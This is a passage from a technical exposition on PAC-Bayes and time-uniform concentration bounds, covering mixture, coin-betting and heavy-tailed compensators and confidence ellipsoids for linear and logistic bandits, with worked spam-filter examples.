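where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to non-integers. Comparing this with the largest likelihood ratio, we find

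log A_t(h) = t·kl(R̂_t(h)‖R(h)) − log c_t(S),

c_t(S) = πΓ(t + 1)R̂_t^S(1 − R̂_t)^(t−S) / (Γ(S + ½)Γ(t − S + ½)).

So c_t(S) is the factor lost by averaging over q instead of knowing the best q beforehand, and we need its worst case over S. Apart from a constant, log c_t(S) equals u(S) + u(t − S), with u(x) = x log x − log Γ(x + ½). The second derivative of u is

1/x − Σ 1/(x + k + ½)², summed over k = 0, 1, 2, ….

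Each term of the sum is the value of 1/y² at the midpoint of the interval from x + k to x + k + 1. Since 1/y² is convex, that is at most its integral over the interval, and the integrals add up to 1/x. The second derivative is therefore nonnegative, u is convex, and the symmetric sum u(S) + u(t − S) is largest at the ends, S = 0 and S = t. Because Γ(½) = √π, the worst case is

C_t = √π·Γ(t + 1)/Γ(t + ½) ≈ √(πt).

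We can check the constant with a single message. If the rule classifies it correctly, the average of 1 − q under the Beta distribution is 1/2 and its largest possible value is 1, so averaging loses a factor of 2, which matches C_1 = 2. At t = 1,000 the penalty log C_t is 4.03 nats, close to ½ log(πt).

Averaging A_t(h) over the prior, applying Ville's inequality once and changing the measure now gives, with probability at least 1 − δ, for all t ≥ 1 and all ρ,

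kl(E_ρ[R̂_t] ‖ E_ρ[R]) ≤ (KL(ρ‖π) + log(C_t/δ))/t.

In the running case the right-hand side is 0.0120, slightly below the 0.0121 given by Maurer's constant, which holds only at a sample size fixed in advance. The exact fixed-sample constant ξ(n) gives a slightly smaller value still. But C_t is the value of c_t(S) for rules with no mistakes or nothing but mistakes. For a rule with 100 mistakes in 1,000, c_t(S) is only 3.68 nats, practically the same as log ξ(1,000). Using c_t(S) at that error rate therefore makes the bound valid at every sample size with practically no loss of tightness.

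| Method | Valid at | Limit on kl at t = 1,000 | Limit on kl at t = 10,000 | Risk bound at t = 1,000 if empirical risk is 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed sample, exact ξ(n) | the planned size | 0.0117 | 0.0013 | 0.033 |
| Fixed sample, Maurer's 2√n | the planned size | 0.0121 | 0.0013 | 0.034 |
| Reverse, frozen at n = 1,000 | all t ≥ 1,000 | 0.0117 | 0.0117 | 0.033 |
| Reverse, stitched, doubling blocks | all t | 0.033 | 0.0023 | 0.059 |
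| Union bound over time, exact ξ(t) | all t | 0.026 | 0.0031 | 0.051 |
| Beta average | all t | 0.0120 | 0.0013 | 0.034 |

The union bound in the table assigns failure probability δ/(t(t + 1)) to sample size t. Even this crude method gives a tighter bound than the stitched reverse bound at 1,000 messages.

*A general recipe for data-adaptive anytime-valid envelopes for iterative algorithms* (2026) explains that, in general, stitching is looser than averaging because it keeps only the largest term of a weighted sum, while the mixture keeps every term. In this case, the lag loosens the limit more than dropping those terms does. Dividing the stitched numerator at 1,000 messages by 1,000 instead of 512 would lower the limit to 0.017.

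The reverse method is still useful for functions of the empirical risk for which nobody has found a suitable forward process, because it needs only convexity. For kl itself, the Beta average gives a tighter bound under weaker assumptions about the data.

### Betting on the losses

*Tighter PAC-Bayes Bounds Through Coin-Betting* (Jang, Jun and colleagues, 2023) proves a stronger bound with the same constant by a different method. The proof above replaced each straight line with the convex curve beneath it, whereas the coin-betting proof keeps the line. With b = (q − p)/(p(1 − p)), the line can be written as 1 + b(ℓ − p), the factor by which a gambler's wealth changes after staking a fraction b on the loss exceeding the risk. The wealth stays nonnegative as long as b lies between −1/(1 − p) and 1/p.

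Their theorem says that, with probability at least 1 − δ, for all t and all ρ,

E_ρ[max over b of Σ log(1 + b(ℓ_i − R(h)))] ≤ KL(ρ‖π) + log(C_t/δ).

The best b depends on the whole sample, so no gambler could have bet it from the start. Orabona and Jun (2021), in *Tight Concentrations and Confidence Sequences from the Regret of Universal Portfolio*, supply the missing step with an investment strategy that, in effect, spreads its money over all constant bets. Its wealth is at least 1/C_t of what the best constant bet would have earned. That wealth is a martingale, and the rest of the proof is familiar. Nobody has to run the strategy, since the proof only needs it to exist. (Chugg and colleagues print π instead of √π in C_t, which leaves their version valid but 0.57 nats looser.)

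For 0–1 losses the left-hand side equals t·E_ρ[kl(R̂_t‖R)], so the betting form doesn't improve on the Beta average for the spam filter. For other losses the left-hand side can be much larger. Suppose every loss in a sample of 1,000 equals 0.1. With 5 nats of divergence, the kl form bounds the risk by 0.153, the same as for a rule with 100 outright mistakes. The betting form gives 0.111 because it is tighter when losses vary little.

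Jang and colleagues replace the logarithm with simpler lower bounds to recover versions of McAllester's bound, Maurer's bound and a variance-dependent bound. All three hold on the same event, so an analyst can compute each and report the smallest without dividing δ among them.

This bound is harder to compute. The unknown R(h) appears inside the maximum, separately for every h, so bounding the risk means finding the largest E_ρ[R] among all assignments of risks that satisfy the inequality. This is a convex problem, which standard software can solve for a small class. With continuous parameters, approximating the average over ρ by random draws lowers the confidence level from 1 − δ to 1 − 3δ. There is also no known formula for the posterior that minimises the bound, to replace the Gibbs posterior.

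Their main experiments use synthetic data, finite classes and posteriors fixed in advance. Sample sizes range from 2 to 32,768, with 20 repetitions at each. In the first experiment, the data are fair coin tosses x, the parameter θ is 0 or 1, and the loss is xθ. The probability that θ = 1 is 0.8 under the prior and 0.9 under the posterior. The second experiment uses Gaussian data and seven parameter values, so the losses are not restricted to 0 and 1. In both, their intervals were consistently narrower than those from four earlier bounds, including Maurer's.

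The gain in the first experiment is modest at larger samples. With δ = 0.05 and 512 heads in 1,024 tosses, their interval for the average risk has width 0.111, against 0.118 for Maurer's. Part of the difference comes from treating the two parameter values separately, since the loss is always zero at θ = 0. In the second experiment, the kl version of their method is very close to Maurer's bound, and the full betting version is tighter than both.

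Another test, with a continuous parameter, used 32 observations and up to 1,024 random draws in each of four groups. The betting interval was narrower than Maurer's only with enough draws. In all these experiments, KL(ρ‖π) is less than one nat (0.04 in the first and 0.15 in the second). The experiments therefore test the concentration part of the bound and provide little evidence about how the bound performs after heavy selection, where KL(ρ‖π) dominates.

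### Replacing the KL divergence

The dominant term is the subject of a follow-up by an overlapping group. Kuzborskij, Jun and colleagues (2024), in *Better-than-KL PAC-Bayes Bounds*, replace KL(ρ‖π) with a divergence adapted from work on online learning by Zhang, Cutkosky and Paschalidis. Let r = dρ/dπ be the density ratio. For a number c > 0, the ZCP divergence is

D(ρ, π; c) = E_π[|r − 1|·√log(1 + c²(r − 1)²)].

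Up to logarithmic factors, it is at most √(KL·TV) + TV, where TV is the total variation distance ½E_π[|r − 1|]. This distance never exceeds 1, so the new divergence is never of larger order than √KL, and it is much smaller when ρ differs from π on only a little of its mass. The main theorem says that, with probability at least 1 − 2δ, for all n and ρ, the risk gap averaged over ρ is at most

(√2·D(ρ, π; √(2n)/δ) + 2 + √log(2√n/δ))/√n.

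The proof splits the average gap into E_π[(r − 1)·gap] + E_π[gap]. The second term doesn't involve the posterior, so an ordinary time-uniform inequality bounds it. For the first term, the proof uses a different change of measure, which replaces e^f in the Donsker–Varadhan formula with a function that grows like exp(f²). A gambler's average wealth bounds the prior average of that function, and the proof applies Ville's inequality once to that wealth.

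The improvement is in the order of growth, but the constants are large. In the running case, with the posterior on one of 148 rules and a total failure probability of 0.05, the slack is 0.55, compared with 0.076 for the Gaussian average over λ. A kl version, whose proof does use a union bound over sample sizes, has a right-hand side of about 0.079, compared with 0.0120 for the Beta average.

Kuzborskij and colleagues give examples in which the KL divergence is very large. For example, if the prior is Gaussian and the posterior puts 99.9% of its weight on that prior and 0.1% on a Gaussian 1,000 times wider, the divergence is at least 498 nats. With 1,000 observations, the KL-based slack is then at least 0.50, while the slack in the ZCP bound is at most 0.24.

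A simpler argument gives an even tighter bound in this example. A PAC-Bayes bound covers all posteriors, so the analyst can apply it to the 99.9% of the mass that stayed at the prior, where the divergence is zero, and assume the worst about the remaining 0.1%, which adds 0.001. With the Gaussian average over λ, the total slack is 0.058. The added 0.001 doesn't shrink as the sample grows, so by the same estimates the ZCP bound becomes tighter after some tens of millions of observations. It remains open whether any bound combines the better order with constants small enough for ordinary samples, and Kuzborskij and colleagues leave the best possible complexity term as an unsolved problem.

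## What replaces Hoeffding's lemma for low-variance or heavy-tailed losses?

The kl bounds are narrow for accurate rules, but they require losses between 0 and 1, and some losses have no upper limit. For example, if ℓ(h, Z) is the cost in dollars of misfiling a message, it is zero for most messages but may be very large when the mistake loses a contract. A different compensator can handle both low error rates and very large losses, and the rest of the supermartingale proof doesn't change.

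### The one step that changes

Hoeffding's lemma enters the proof only where we check the newest factor. Write μ_i(h) for the mean of the loss ℓ_i(h) given the past, and suppose that some quantity c_i(h) satisfies

E[exp(λ(μ_i(h) − ℓ_i(h)) − c_i(h)) | F_{i−1}] ≤ 1.

The product of these factors over i = 1, …, t is then a nonnegative supermartingale that starts at 1. The remaining steps of the proof then give, with probability at least 1 − δ, for all t and all ρ,

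λ Σ E_ρ[μ_i − ℓ_i] ≤ Σ E_ρ[c_i] + KL(ρ‖π) + log(1/δ).

This is the sub-ψ pattern with an unspecified compensator c_i(h). Hoeffding's lemma gives c_i = λ²/8 for every hypothesis, but in general c_i(h) may differ between hypotheses. It may also depend on the loss ℓ_i(h), because it is inside the expectation.

### Nonnegative losses with a finite second moment

For x ≥ 0 we have e^(−x) ≤ 1 − x + x²/2. The two sides agree at x = 0, and the right side minus the left has slope e^(−x) − 1 + x, which is never negative. Put x = λℓ_i(h), take the mean given the past, and write m_i(h) = E[ℓ_i(h)² | F_{i−1}] for the second moment. Then

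E[exp(−λℓ_i) | F_{i−1}] ≤ 1 − λμ_i + λ²m_i/2 ≤ exp(−λμ_i + λ²m_i/2),

where the last step uses 1 + y ≤ e^y. The past determines μ_i and m_i, so we can multiply both sides by exp(λμ_i − λ²m_i/2). This gives the required one-step inequality with c_i = λ²m_i/2, and the process is

exp(λ Σ (μ_i − ℓ_i) − (λ²/2) Σ m_i).

If the mean R(h) and the second moment m(h) do not change over time, the resulting bound, which Chugg and colleagues believed to be new, is

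E_ρ[R] ≤ E_ρ[R̂_t] + (λ/2)E_ρ[m] + (KL(ρ‖π) + log(1/δ))/(λt).

A 0–1 loss equals its own square, so m(h) = R(h). For rules with a risk of 0.02, the compensator is λ²/100, which is 12.5 times smaller than λ²/8. With 5 nats of divergence, δ = 0.05 and 1,000 messages, the slack is 0.01λ + 0.0080/λ. Its minimum is 0.018, at λ ≈ 0.89, compared with 0.063 from Hoeffding's lemma. Keeping the old λ of 0.253 still reduces the slack to 0.034.

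The figure of 0.018 depends on knowing the second moment, which here is the very risk that the analyst wants to bound. For losses in [0, 1] there is a way out. Since ℓ² ≤ ℓ, the second moment is at most R(h), and we can move that term to the left. For any λ below 2 this gives

E_ρ[R] ≤ (E_ρ[R̂_t] + (KL(ρ‖π) + log(1/δ))/(λt)) / (1 − λ/2).

If the average empirical risk is 0.02, the best λ is 0.58 and the bound is 0.048, a slack of 0.028. Not knowing the second moment therefore adds about 0.01.

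### Why the upper tail needs no limit

The second-moment proof doesn't require an upper bound on the losses. When losses are nonnegative, the exponent λ(μ_i − ℓ_i) is at most λμ_i, and a very large loss pushes the exponential towards zero. An upper bound on the risk fails when the observed losses are too far below their means, and a single loss can fall below its mean by at most μ_i.

When one instead bounds the empirical risk from above, a single huge loss can push it far above its mean. For this direction, with losses up to H, Chugg and colleagues use the compensator (m_i/H²)(e^(λH) − λH − 1), which grows exponentially in H.

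The second moment still matters because a sample can miss rare, large losses. Suppose a rule costs $1,000,000 on one message in a million and nothing on the others. Its risk is $1 per message, but with probability 99.9% a sample of 1,000 messages contains no loss at all. From such a sample alone, no calculation can distinguish this rule from a harmless one. The second moment is 10⁶, and the bound, with the best λ, has a slack of $126. The bound is loose but valid, and it requires an upper limit on the second moment that the analyst must get from outside the sample.

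### Bernstein's compensator

The second moment is larger than the variance, sometimes much larger. For a loss with mean 10 and standard deviation 1, the second moment is 101, so a bound based on it has about ten times the slack of one based on the variance.

Bernstein's inequality uses the conditional variance v_i(h) = E[(μ_i − ℓ_i)² | F_{i−1}]. The ratio (e^x − 1 − x)/x² increases with x and equals e − 2 at x = 1, so

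e^x ≤ 1 + x + (e − 2)x² for all x ≤ 1.

Put x = λ(μ_i − ℓ_i), which is at most 1 if the losses lie in [0, 1] and λ ≤ 1. The linear term has mean zero, which leaves c_i = (e − 2)λ²v_i. The process is exp(λ Σ (μ_i − ℓ_i) − (e − 2)λ² Σ v_i), and for losses with constant mean and variance the bound reads

E_ρ[R] ≤ E_ρ[R̂_t] + (e − 2)λE_ρ[v] + (KL(ρ‖π) + log(1/δ))/(λt).

Seldin and colleagues built their bandit bound on this process. In the low-risk case, v = 0.0196 and the slack is 0.021. This is slightly worse than the second-moment bound because the constant e − 2 ≈ 0.72 is large enough to cover x up to 1, while here x never exceeds 0.02.

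Chugg and colleagues also treat unbounded losses that satisfy Bernstein's condition, which limits every higher moment:

|E[(ℓ_i − μ_i)^k | F_{i−1}]| ≤ ½σ²k!b^(k−2) for k = 2, 3, ….

Expanding the exponential and summing a geometric series gives the compensator λ²σ²/(2(1 − bλ)) for λ < 1/b. Losses in [0, 1] satisfy the condition with b = 1/3, which gives a slack of 0.020 in the low-risk case. The condition excludes heavy tails because it requires large deviations to be exponentially rare.

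### A compensator computed from the losses

Both Bernstein compensators contain an unknown variance. In 2019, Mhammedi and colleagues derived the "unexpected Bernstein" inequality from an inequality of Fan and colleagues. It replaces the unknown variance with the observed losses.

For λ between 0 and 1, write g(λ) = −log(1 − λ) − λ. The power series of the logarithm gives

−log(1 − λx) − λx = λ²x²/2 + λ³x³/3 + ….

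When x is in [0, 1], each power x^k is at most x², so the sum is at most g(λ)x². Rearranging yields

exp(−λx − g(λ)x²) ≤ 1 − λx.

Now put x = ℓ_i and take the mean given the past. The right-hand side becomes 1 − λμ_i, which is at most e^(−λμ_i), so c_i = g(λ)ℓ_i² satisfies the one-step inequality. (Chugg and colleagues print the inequality without its outer expectation, and in that form it fails whenever the loss is zero and its mean is positive.) The process is exp(λ Σ (μ_i − ℓ_i) − g(λ) Σ ℓ_i²), and for a constant risk the bound is

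E_ρ[R] ≤ E_ρ[R̂_t] + (g(λ)/(λt)) Σ E_ρ[ℓ_i²] + (KL(ρ‖π) + log(1/δ))/(λt).

An analyst can compute every term on the right-hand side, but the losses must have a known upper limit, here 1. Fan's inequality allows x to be arbitrarily far below zero, and *Type-II Error Bounds for Test Supermartingales from Lower-Tail Hypotheses* (2026) notes that this one-sided restriction allows the other tail to be arbitrarily heavy. In the risk bound, the restriction applies to large losses. A compensator based on the sample can't account for a very large loss that isn't in the sample, so the analyst has to rule such losses out.

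For a 0–1 loss the bound simplifies to

E_ρ[R] ≤ (−log(1 − λ)/λ) E_ρ[R̂_t] + (KL(ρ‖π) + log(1/δ))/(λt).

With an average empirical risk of 0.02, the best λ is 0.54 and the bound is 0.044. The posterior that minimises the bound multiplies a rule's weight by 1 − λ for each mistake. Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues reach the same formula by relaxing the fixed-sample kl bound. Their version holds for all λ at once but includes the extra log ξ(n) term. The kl bound with the Beta average gives 0.050 and doesn't require choosing λ.

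Squaring the raw loss makes the bound needlessly loose when losses are steady but not small. A tighter option is to subtract a forecast p_i(h) in [0, 1], such as the average of the rule's earlier losses, and use c_i = g(λ)(ℓ_i − p_i)². Fan's inequality with x = ℓ_i − p_i shows that the bound holds for any predictable forecast, even a bad one. In the earlier sample, where all 1,000 losses equal 0.1, and with 5 nats of divergence, squaring the raw loss bounds the risk by 0.118 at the best λ. The centred version gives 0.108 with a first forecast of zero and λ = 0.99. The kl form gives 0.153 and the betting form gives 0.111.

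### The process of Bercu and Touati

A process that Bernard Bercu and Abderrahmen Touati found in 2008 combines observed squares with conditional variances. It rests on an inequality that holds for every real x:

exp(x − x²/6) ≤ 1 + x + x²/3.

To prove it, take logarithms and let D(x) = log(1 + x + x²/3) − x + x²/6. The derivative of D is (x³/9)/(1 + x + x²/3). The denominator is always positive, so D decreases for x < 0 and increases for x > 0. Since D(0) = 0, D is never negative.

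With x = λ(μ_i − ℓ_i), the linear term again has mean zero, and the compensator is c_i = (λ²/6)((μ_i − ℓ_i)² + 2v_i). The process is therefore

exp(λ Σ (μ_i − ℓ_i) − (λ²/6) Σ ((μ_i − ℓ_i)² + 2v_i)).

The losses here can be positive or negative, and λ can also be negative, which gives a bound in the other direction. The proof requires only finite variance.

Haddouche and Guedj built their bounds for losses with bounded variance on this process. Because (μ_i − ℓ_i)² contains the unknown mean, they work with the raw squares. For independent, nonnegative losses from one distribution, Chugg and colleagues give a version with slightly smaller constants. With probability at least 1 − δ, for all t and ρ,

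E_ρ[R] ≤ E_ρ[R̂_t] + (λ/(6t)) Σ E_ρ[ℓ_i²] + (λ/3)E_ρ[m] + (KL(ρ‖π) + log(1/δ))/(λt).

A third of the second-moment term now comes from the data, and the other two thirds still depend on the unknown expected value of ℓ_i². When the observed average of ℓ_i² equals that expected value, the bound is the same as the version that uses only the expected value. The original process is still better for losses with a large mean, because it depends on the variance rather than the second moment.

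The table compares the compensators for a 0–1 loss when risk and empirical risk are both 0.02. The divergence is 5 nats, t = 1,000, and each row uses its own best λ.

| Compensator per message | Losses allowed | What the analyst must know | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding, λ²/8 | in [0, 1] | the range | 0.063 |
| Bernstein, (e − 2)λ²v | in [0, 1] | a limit on the variance | 0.021 |
| Second moment, λ²m/2 | nonnegative | a limit on the second moment | 0.018 |
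| Second moment, using ℓ² ≤ ℓ | in [0, 1] | the range | 0.028 |
| Unexpected Bernstein, g(λ)ℓ² | at most 1 | the upper limit | 0.024 |
| Bercu–Touati, (λ²/6)((μ − ℓ)² + 2v) | either sign | a limit on the variance | 0.018 |

In these theorems, "bounded variance" must mean that the variance is below a known number. If the variance is merely finite, the inequality holds, but its right-hand side contains an unknown quantity. This limit can differ between hypotheses. Under the "hypothesis-dependent range" condition of Haddouche and colleagues (2021), each hypothesis h has its own largest possible loss b(h), with no common maximum. The second moment of h's loss is then at most b(h)², so the bound of Haddouche and Guedj becomes computable.

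### General tails without a λ to choose

Haddouche and Guedj's bound requires λ in advance. Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues set out to remove that choice for a wide range of losses, at a fixed sample size n. They assume a known function ψ with

log E[exp(λ(R(h) − ℓ(h, Z)))] ≤ ψ(λ)

for every h and every λ in some interval that starts at 0. The compensator is then ψ(λ). For losses with Gaussian-like tails and variance parameter σ², for example, it can be λ²σ²/2.

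The best λ depends on the divergence, so they sort outcomes by KL(ρ‖π) rounded up to a whole number k between 1 and n. Each k has a best λ that is known in advance, and a union bound covers all n cases. With probability at least 1 − δ, for all ρ with divergence at most n,

E_ρ[R] ≤ E_ρ[R̂_n] + min over λ of (ψ(λ) + A)/λ, where A = (KL(ρ‖π) + log(en/δ))/n.

The method's main advantage over hand-built grids is that it doesn't require a formula for the best λ. With ψ(λ) = λ²/8, the slack in the original running example is 0.089, compared with 0.073 for the ten-value grid. A second version removes the need for an upper limit on k by letting the allowance depend on the divergence, and its slack is 0.081.

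For losses with only a bounded second moment, they optimise the bound of Haddouche and Guedj in the same way. The result has a slack of

√((2/3)s²(KL(ρ‖π) + log(ξ′(n)/δ))/n),

where s² is the average of the observed squares, plus twice the expected square, plus 1, and ξ′(n) = 2en(n + 1)² log(en). The constants are large. For a 0–1 loss with risk 0.02, the slack at n = 1,000 is about 0.15, which is worse than Hoeffding's.

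For nonnegative losses, the first theorem already applies wherever this second one does, although Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues present the second as more general because it requires a condition on one moment instead of all of them. The first theorem's condition involves the exponential of −ℓ, which is finite however heavy the upper tail is, and the second-moment proof shows that ψ(λ) = λ²m/2 satisfies it whenever m bounds all the second moments. Substituting this ψ gives a slack of √(2m(KL(ρ‖π) + log(en/δ))/n), or 0.025 in the same case.

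The union bound over n extends the result to all sample sizes. It is unnecessary with independent data, because each fixed λ already gives a supermartingale with compensator ψ(λ), and λ can be chosen from a finite grid.

Another approach changes the estimate instead of the compensator. *PAC-Bayes under potentially heavy tails* (2019) replaces the average loss with a robust estimate due to Catoni. It divides each loss by a scale s, applies a function that equals u − u³/6 for |u| ≤ √2 and is constant on either side of that range, averages the results, and multiplies by s. This limits how much any single observation can change the estimate. The bound assumes bounded second and third moments and resembles the one for bounded losses, but Alquier points out that one of its terms slows convergence when the tails are heavier than Gaussian.

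### Losses with infinite variance

Some losses are so heavy-tailed that their variance is infinite. Chugg and colleagues left open whether a time-uniform PAC-Bayes bound is possible when only the p-th moment is finite, for some p between 1 and 2. Hongjian Wang and Aaditya Ramdas had found suitable supermartingales in 2023, but these give no closed-form expression for the risk, so a bound built from them is hard to use.

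Work since then has mostly addressed fixed sample sizes. *A note on generalization bounds for losses with finite moments* (Rodríguez-Gálvez, Rivasplata and colleagues, 2024) truncates each loss at a threshold T that grows with the sample size n. An ordinary PAC-Bayes bound covers the part of the loss below T, and the moment assumption limits the part above it. If E[ℓ^p] ≤ m_p for every hypothesis, the added term shrinks like n^(−(p−1)/p), which is n^(−1/3) for p = 1.5 and n^(−1/2) for p = 2. The bound also multiplies the truncated empirical risk by a factor above 1, and bringing that factor closer to 1 enlarges the added term.

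Their formula for the contribution of losses above T to the mean omits the term T times the probability of exceeding T. The correct upper bound is m_p/T^(p−1), but they give m_p/((p − 1)T^(p−1)). For 1 < p ≤ 2, the range that matters here, their expression is at least as large as the correct one, so it is still a valid bound.

*Generalization Bounds Under Heavy-Tailed Losses* (Aminian, 2026) also proves PAC-Bayes bounds under a bounded moment of order 1 + ε, for ε between 0 and 1. The rate for n training samples is n^(−ε/(1+ε)), the same rate with p = 1 + ε.

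A union bound over n turns the truncation result into a time-uniform one, and in that sense the question had an answer by 2024. For nonnegative losses, which are the ones Chugg and colleagues study, there is also a direct answer with a single supermartingale. The quantity e^(−x) − 1 + x is at most x and at most x²/2 for x ≥ 0. It is therefore at most any weighted geometric mean of the two, and the weights 2 − p and p − 1 give

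e^(−x) ≤ 1 − x + x^(2−p)(x²/2)^(p−1) = 1 − x + 2^(1−p)x^p.

From here the second-moment proof applies word for word, with compensator 2^(1−p)λ^p m_p. With probability at least 1 − δ, for all t and all ρ,

E_ρ[R] ≤ E_ρ[R̂_t] + 2^(1−p)λ^(p−1)m_p + (KL(ρ‖π) + log(1/δ))/(λt).

At p = 2 this is the earlier bound. With the best λ for a planned sample size t, the slack shrinks at the rate t^(−(p−1)/p), and a grid of λ values gives nearly the same slack at other sample sizes. In the running example with p = 1.5 and m_p = 1, the best λ is 0.08 and the slack is 0.30, while the added term in the truncation bound is at least 0.78. A loss with a second moment of 1 would have a slack of 0.126. A hundred times more data would reduce that slack by a factor of 10, but would reduce the slack at p = 1.5 by a factor of only 4.6.

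This argument doesn't extend to losses that can take either sign. A very negative loss makes λ(μ_i − ℓ_i) very large, and if we assume only a finite p-th moment, the mean of exp(λ(μ_i − ℓ_i)) may be infinite. No compensator can fix that for the plain average loss, so a bound for such losses has to start from a robust estimate, as the processes of Wang and Ramdas do. The remaining open problem is to find a usable closed form in that setting.

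## What has the argument proved for data that arrive in sequence?

So far, the filter has not affected which messages arrive. Suppose instead that a mail provider runs one filter setting each day and learns only how satisfied users were with that setting. This is a bandit problem, in which a learner repeatedly picks an action and sees only that action's reward. Each choice depends on earlier rewards, so the observations are not independent. The supermartingale argument still applies because it uses only means given the past. It also matters more that the bound holds at every sample size, since the learner acts on it every day.

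### An ellipsoid for linear rewards

In a linear bandit, a vector of d features describes each action. The reward on day i is y_i = ⟨x_i, w*⟩ + η_i, where x_i is the feature vector of the action chosen that day, w* is an unknown vector of weights and η_i is noise. Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári (2011), in *Online Least Squares Estimation with Self-Normalized Processes*, construct a region around the estimated weights that, with probability at least 1 − δ, contains w* on every day.

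They assume that E[exp(γη_i) | past] ≤ exp(γ²R²/2) for every real γ. Hoeffding's lemma gives this with R = 1/2 for rewards in [0, 1], but R = 1 keeps the algebra short. Let S_t be the sum of η_i x_i over the first t days and V_t the sum of the matrices x_i x_iᵀ. For any fixed vector θ, define

M_t(θ) = exp(⟨θ, S_t⟩ − ½θᵀV_tθ).

The newest factor in M_t(θ) is exp(η_t⟨θ, x_t⟩ − ½⟨θ, x_t⟩²). The learner picks x_t before the noise η_t arrives, so we can set γ = ⟨θ, x_t⟩, which shows that the factor has conditional mean at most 1. M_t(θ) is therefore a nonnegative supermartingale that starts at 1. The vector θ plays the same role as λ, but it has a direction as well as a size.

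Now average over θ under a Gaussian with mean zero and covariance U⁻¹, where U is a positive definite matrix fixed in advance. Write W_t = V_t + U. Completing the square, as in the earlier average over λ, gives

A_t = √(det U / det W_t) · exp(½S_tᵀW_t⁻¹S_t).

By Ville's inequality, with probability at least 1 − δ, for all t,

S_tᵀW_t⁻¹S_t ≤ log(det W_t / det U) + 2 log(1/δ).

Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues apply Markov's inequality at a stopping time, which they choose to be the first time the bound fails. This amounts to proving Ville's inequality. They note that de la Peña, Klass and Lai published a less general version in 2004. Two of the displayed formulas in their own paper multiply by the determinant of U where they should divide by it.

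The learner can't observe S_t but can compute the regularised least-squares estimate ŵ_t = W_t⁻¹ Σ y_i x_i. Take U = uI, where I is the identity matrix, and suppose that w* has length at most B. Then ŵ_t − w* = W_t⁻¹(S_t − uw*), and the triangle inequality gives, for general R,

√((ŵ_t − w*)ᵀW_t(ŵ_t − w*)) ≤ R√(log(det W_t / det U) + 2 log(1/δ)) + B√u.

This region is an ellipsoid centred at ŵ_t, narrow in the directions the learner has tried often. For example, let d = 5, R = B = u = 1 and δ = 0.05, and suppose the learner has tried each of five perpendicular unit vectors 200 times. The right-hand side is 6.7, so the error in any direction is at most 6.7/√201, or 0.47. A union bound over days, with the same Gaussian average and a failure probability of δ/(t(t + 1)) for day t, would raise 6.7 to 8.8. The 2008 ellipsoid of Dani and colleagues, as Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues quote it, has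 273 in place of 6.7. Most of the improvement over the 2008 result must therefore come from parts of the proof other than avoiding the union bound.

The learner then acts optimistically, choosing the action with the highest reward that any weight vector in the ellipsoid allows. If w* is in the ellipsoid, this optimistic reward is at least the best action's true reward, so the learner's shortfall that day, called the regret, is at most the width of the ellipsoid in the direction of the chosen action. Adding up the widths gives a bound on total regret over T days that grows like d√T, apart from logarithmic factors. This argument requires the ellipsoid to contain w* every day, including days when the action depended on earlier ellipsoids.

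### A posterior in place of the integral

The derivation so far used a prior over θ but no posterior. Chugg and Ramdas (2026), in *A variational approach to dimension-free self-normalized concentration*, obtain the same bound by a change of measure. Keep the Gaussian prior, and let ρ be Gaussian with mean m = W_t⁻¹S_t and covariance W_t⁻¹. Then

E_ρ[log M_t(θ)] = mᵀS_t − ½mᵀV_tm − ½tr(V_tW_t⁻¹),

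KL(ρ‖π) = ½[log(det W_t / det U) + mᵀUm + tr(UW_t⁻¹) − d].

The two traces add up to d, which cancels, and the terms in m combine to ½S_tᵀW_t⁻¹S_t. The general PAC-Bayes theorem then gives the earlier inequality with the same constants. The bound gets no looser because ρ is the Gibbs distribution for log M_t, which makes the change of measure an equality.

The new route is useful when the integral has no convenient form. Some kinds of noise satisfy the exponential inequality only for multipliers below a limit, which rules out a Gaussian prior on all vectors. For these, Chugg and Ramdas use uniform distributions on two ellipsoids inside the unit ball. The divergence is the logarithm of the ratio of their volumes, which again equals ½ log(det W_t / det U). For a compensator function ψ for which ψ(λ)/λ² never decreases, and a λ fixed in advance, they prove that with probability at least 1 −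 δ, for all t,

√(S_tᵀW_t⁻¹S_t) ≤ (½ log(det W_t / det U) + log(1/δ) + 2vψ(λ)) / (λ√v(1 − √α_t)).

Here v is the smallest eigenvalue of U, and α_t is the largest value of θᵀUθ/θᵀW_tθ over all directions θ. The proof uses Ville's inequality, so the bound also holds at any stopping time.

Chugg and Ramdas call a bound dimension-free if it has no separate factor that depends only on d, but the determinant can still grow with d. In the example, its logarithm is 26.5, or 5.3 for each of the five directions. If the actions had 1,000 features but used only five directions, the Gaussian bound would be unchanged, but the general bound would be infinite because α_t = 1 as long as any direction remains untried.

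Once the learner has explored every direction, the general bound is only moderately looser than the one from the exact integral. With Gaussian-type noise and the ideal λ, it limits √(S_tᵀW_t⁻¹S_t) to 8.7 in the example, compared with 5.7 from the exact integral. Stitching together bounds for periods in which the determinant doubles avoids the need to guess λ. In the paper's simulation with d = 20, a rival bound that depends on the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue of V_t was tighter below roughly 200 observations. After that, which bound was tighter depended on how fast the determinant grew.

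### Yes-or-no rewards

A linear model suits a satisfaction score better than a yes-or-no answer. In a generalised linear model, the mean reward is a fixed function of ⟨x, w*⟩. The logistic model, for example, gives "yes" the probability 1/(1 + exp(−⟨x, w*⟩)).

Lee, Yun and Jun (2024), in *A Unified Confidence Sequence for Generalized Linear Models, with Applications to Bandits*, start from a likelihood ratio for each candidate w, which is the probability of the observed rewards under w divided by their probability under w*. Each new reward multiplies the ratio by a factor with conditional mean exactly 1, so the ratio is a martingale, and there is no λ to choose. The logarithm of the ratio is L_t(w*) − L_t(w), where L_t(w) is the negative log-likelihood.

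The prior is uniform on a convex set Θ of allowed weights, all of length at most B. Let ŵ_t be the most likely vector in Θ. The posterior is uniform on a copy of Θ shrunk towards ŵ_t by a factor c. The copy has c^d times the volume of Θ, so the divergence is d log(1/c). Every point in it lies within 2Bc of ŵ_t. If the slope of L_t is at most G_t, Ville's inequality and the change of measure give, for all t and all c between 0 and 1,

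L_t(w*) − L_t(ŵ_t) ≤ log(1/δ) + d log(1/c) + 2BG_tc.

The learner may choose c after seeing the data because c belongs to the posterior. If d/(2BG_t) is below 1, setting c to that value turns the last two terms into d log(2eBG_t/d). For a logistic model with d = 2, B = 10 and δ = 0.05, the right-hand side is about 31.6 after 10,000 rounds.

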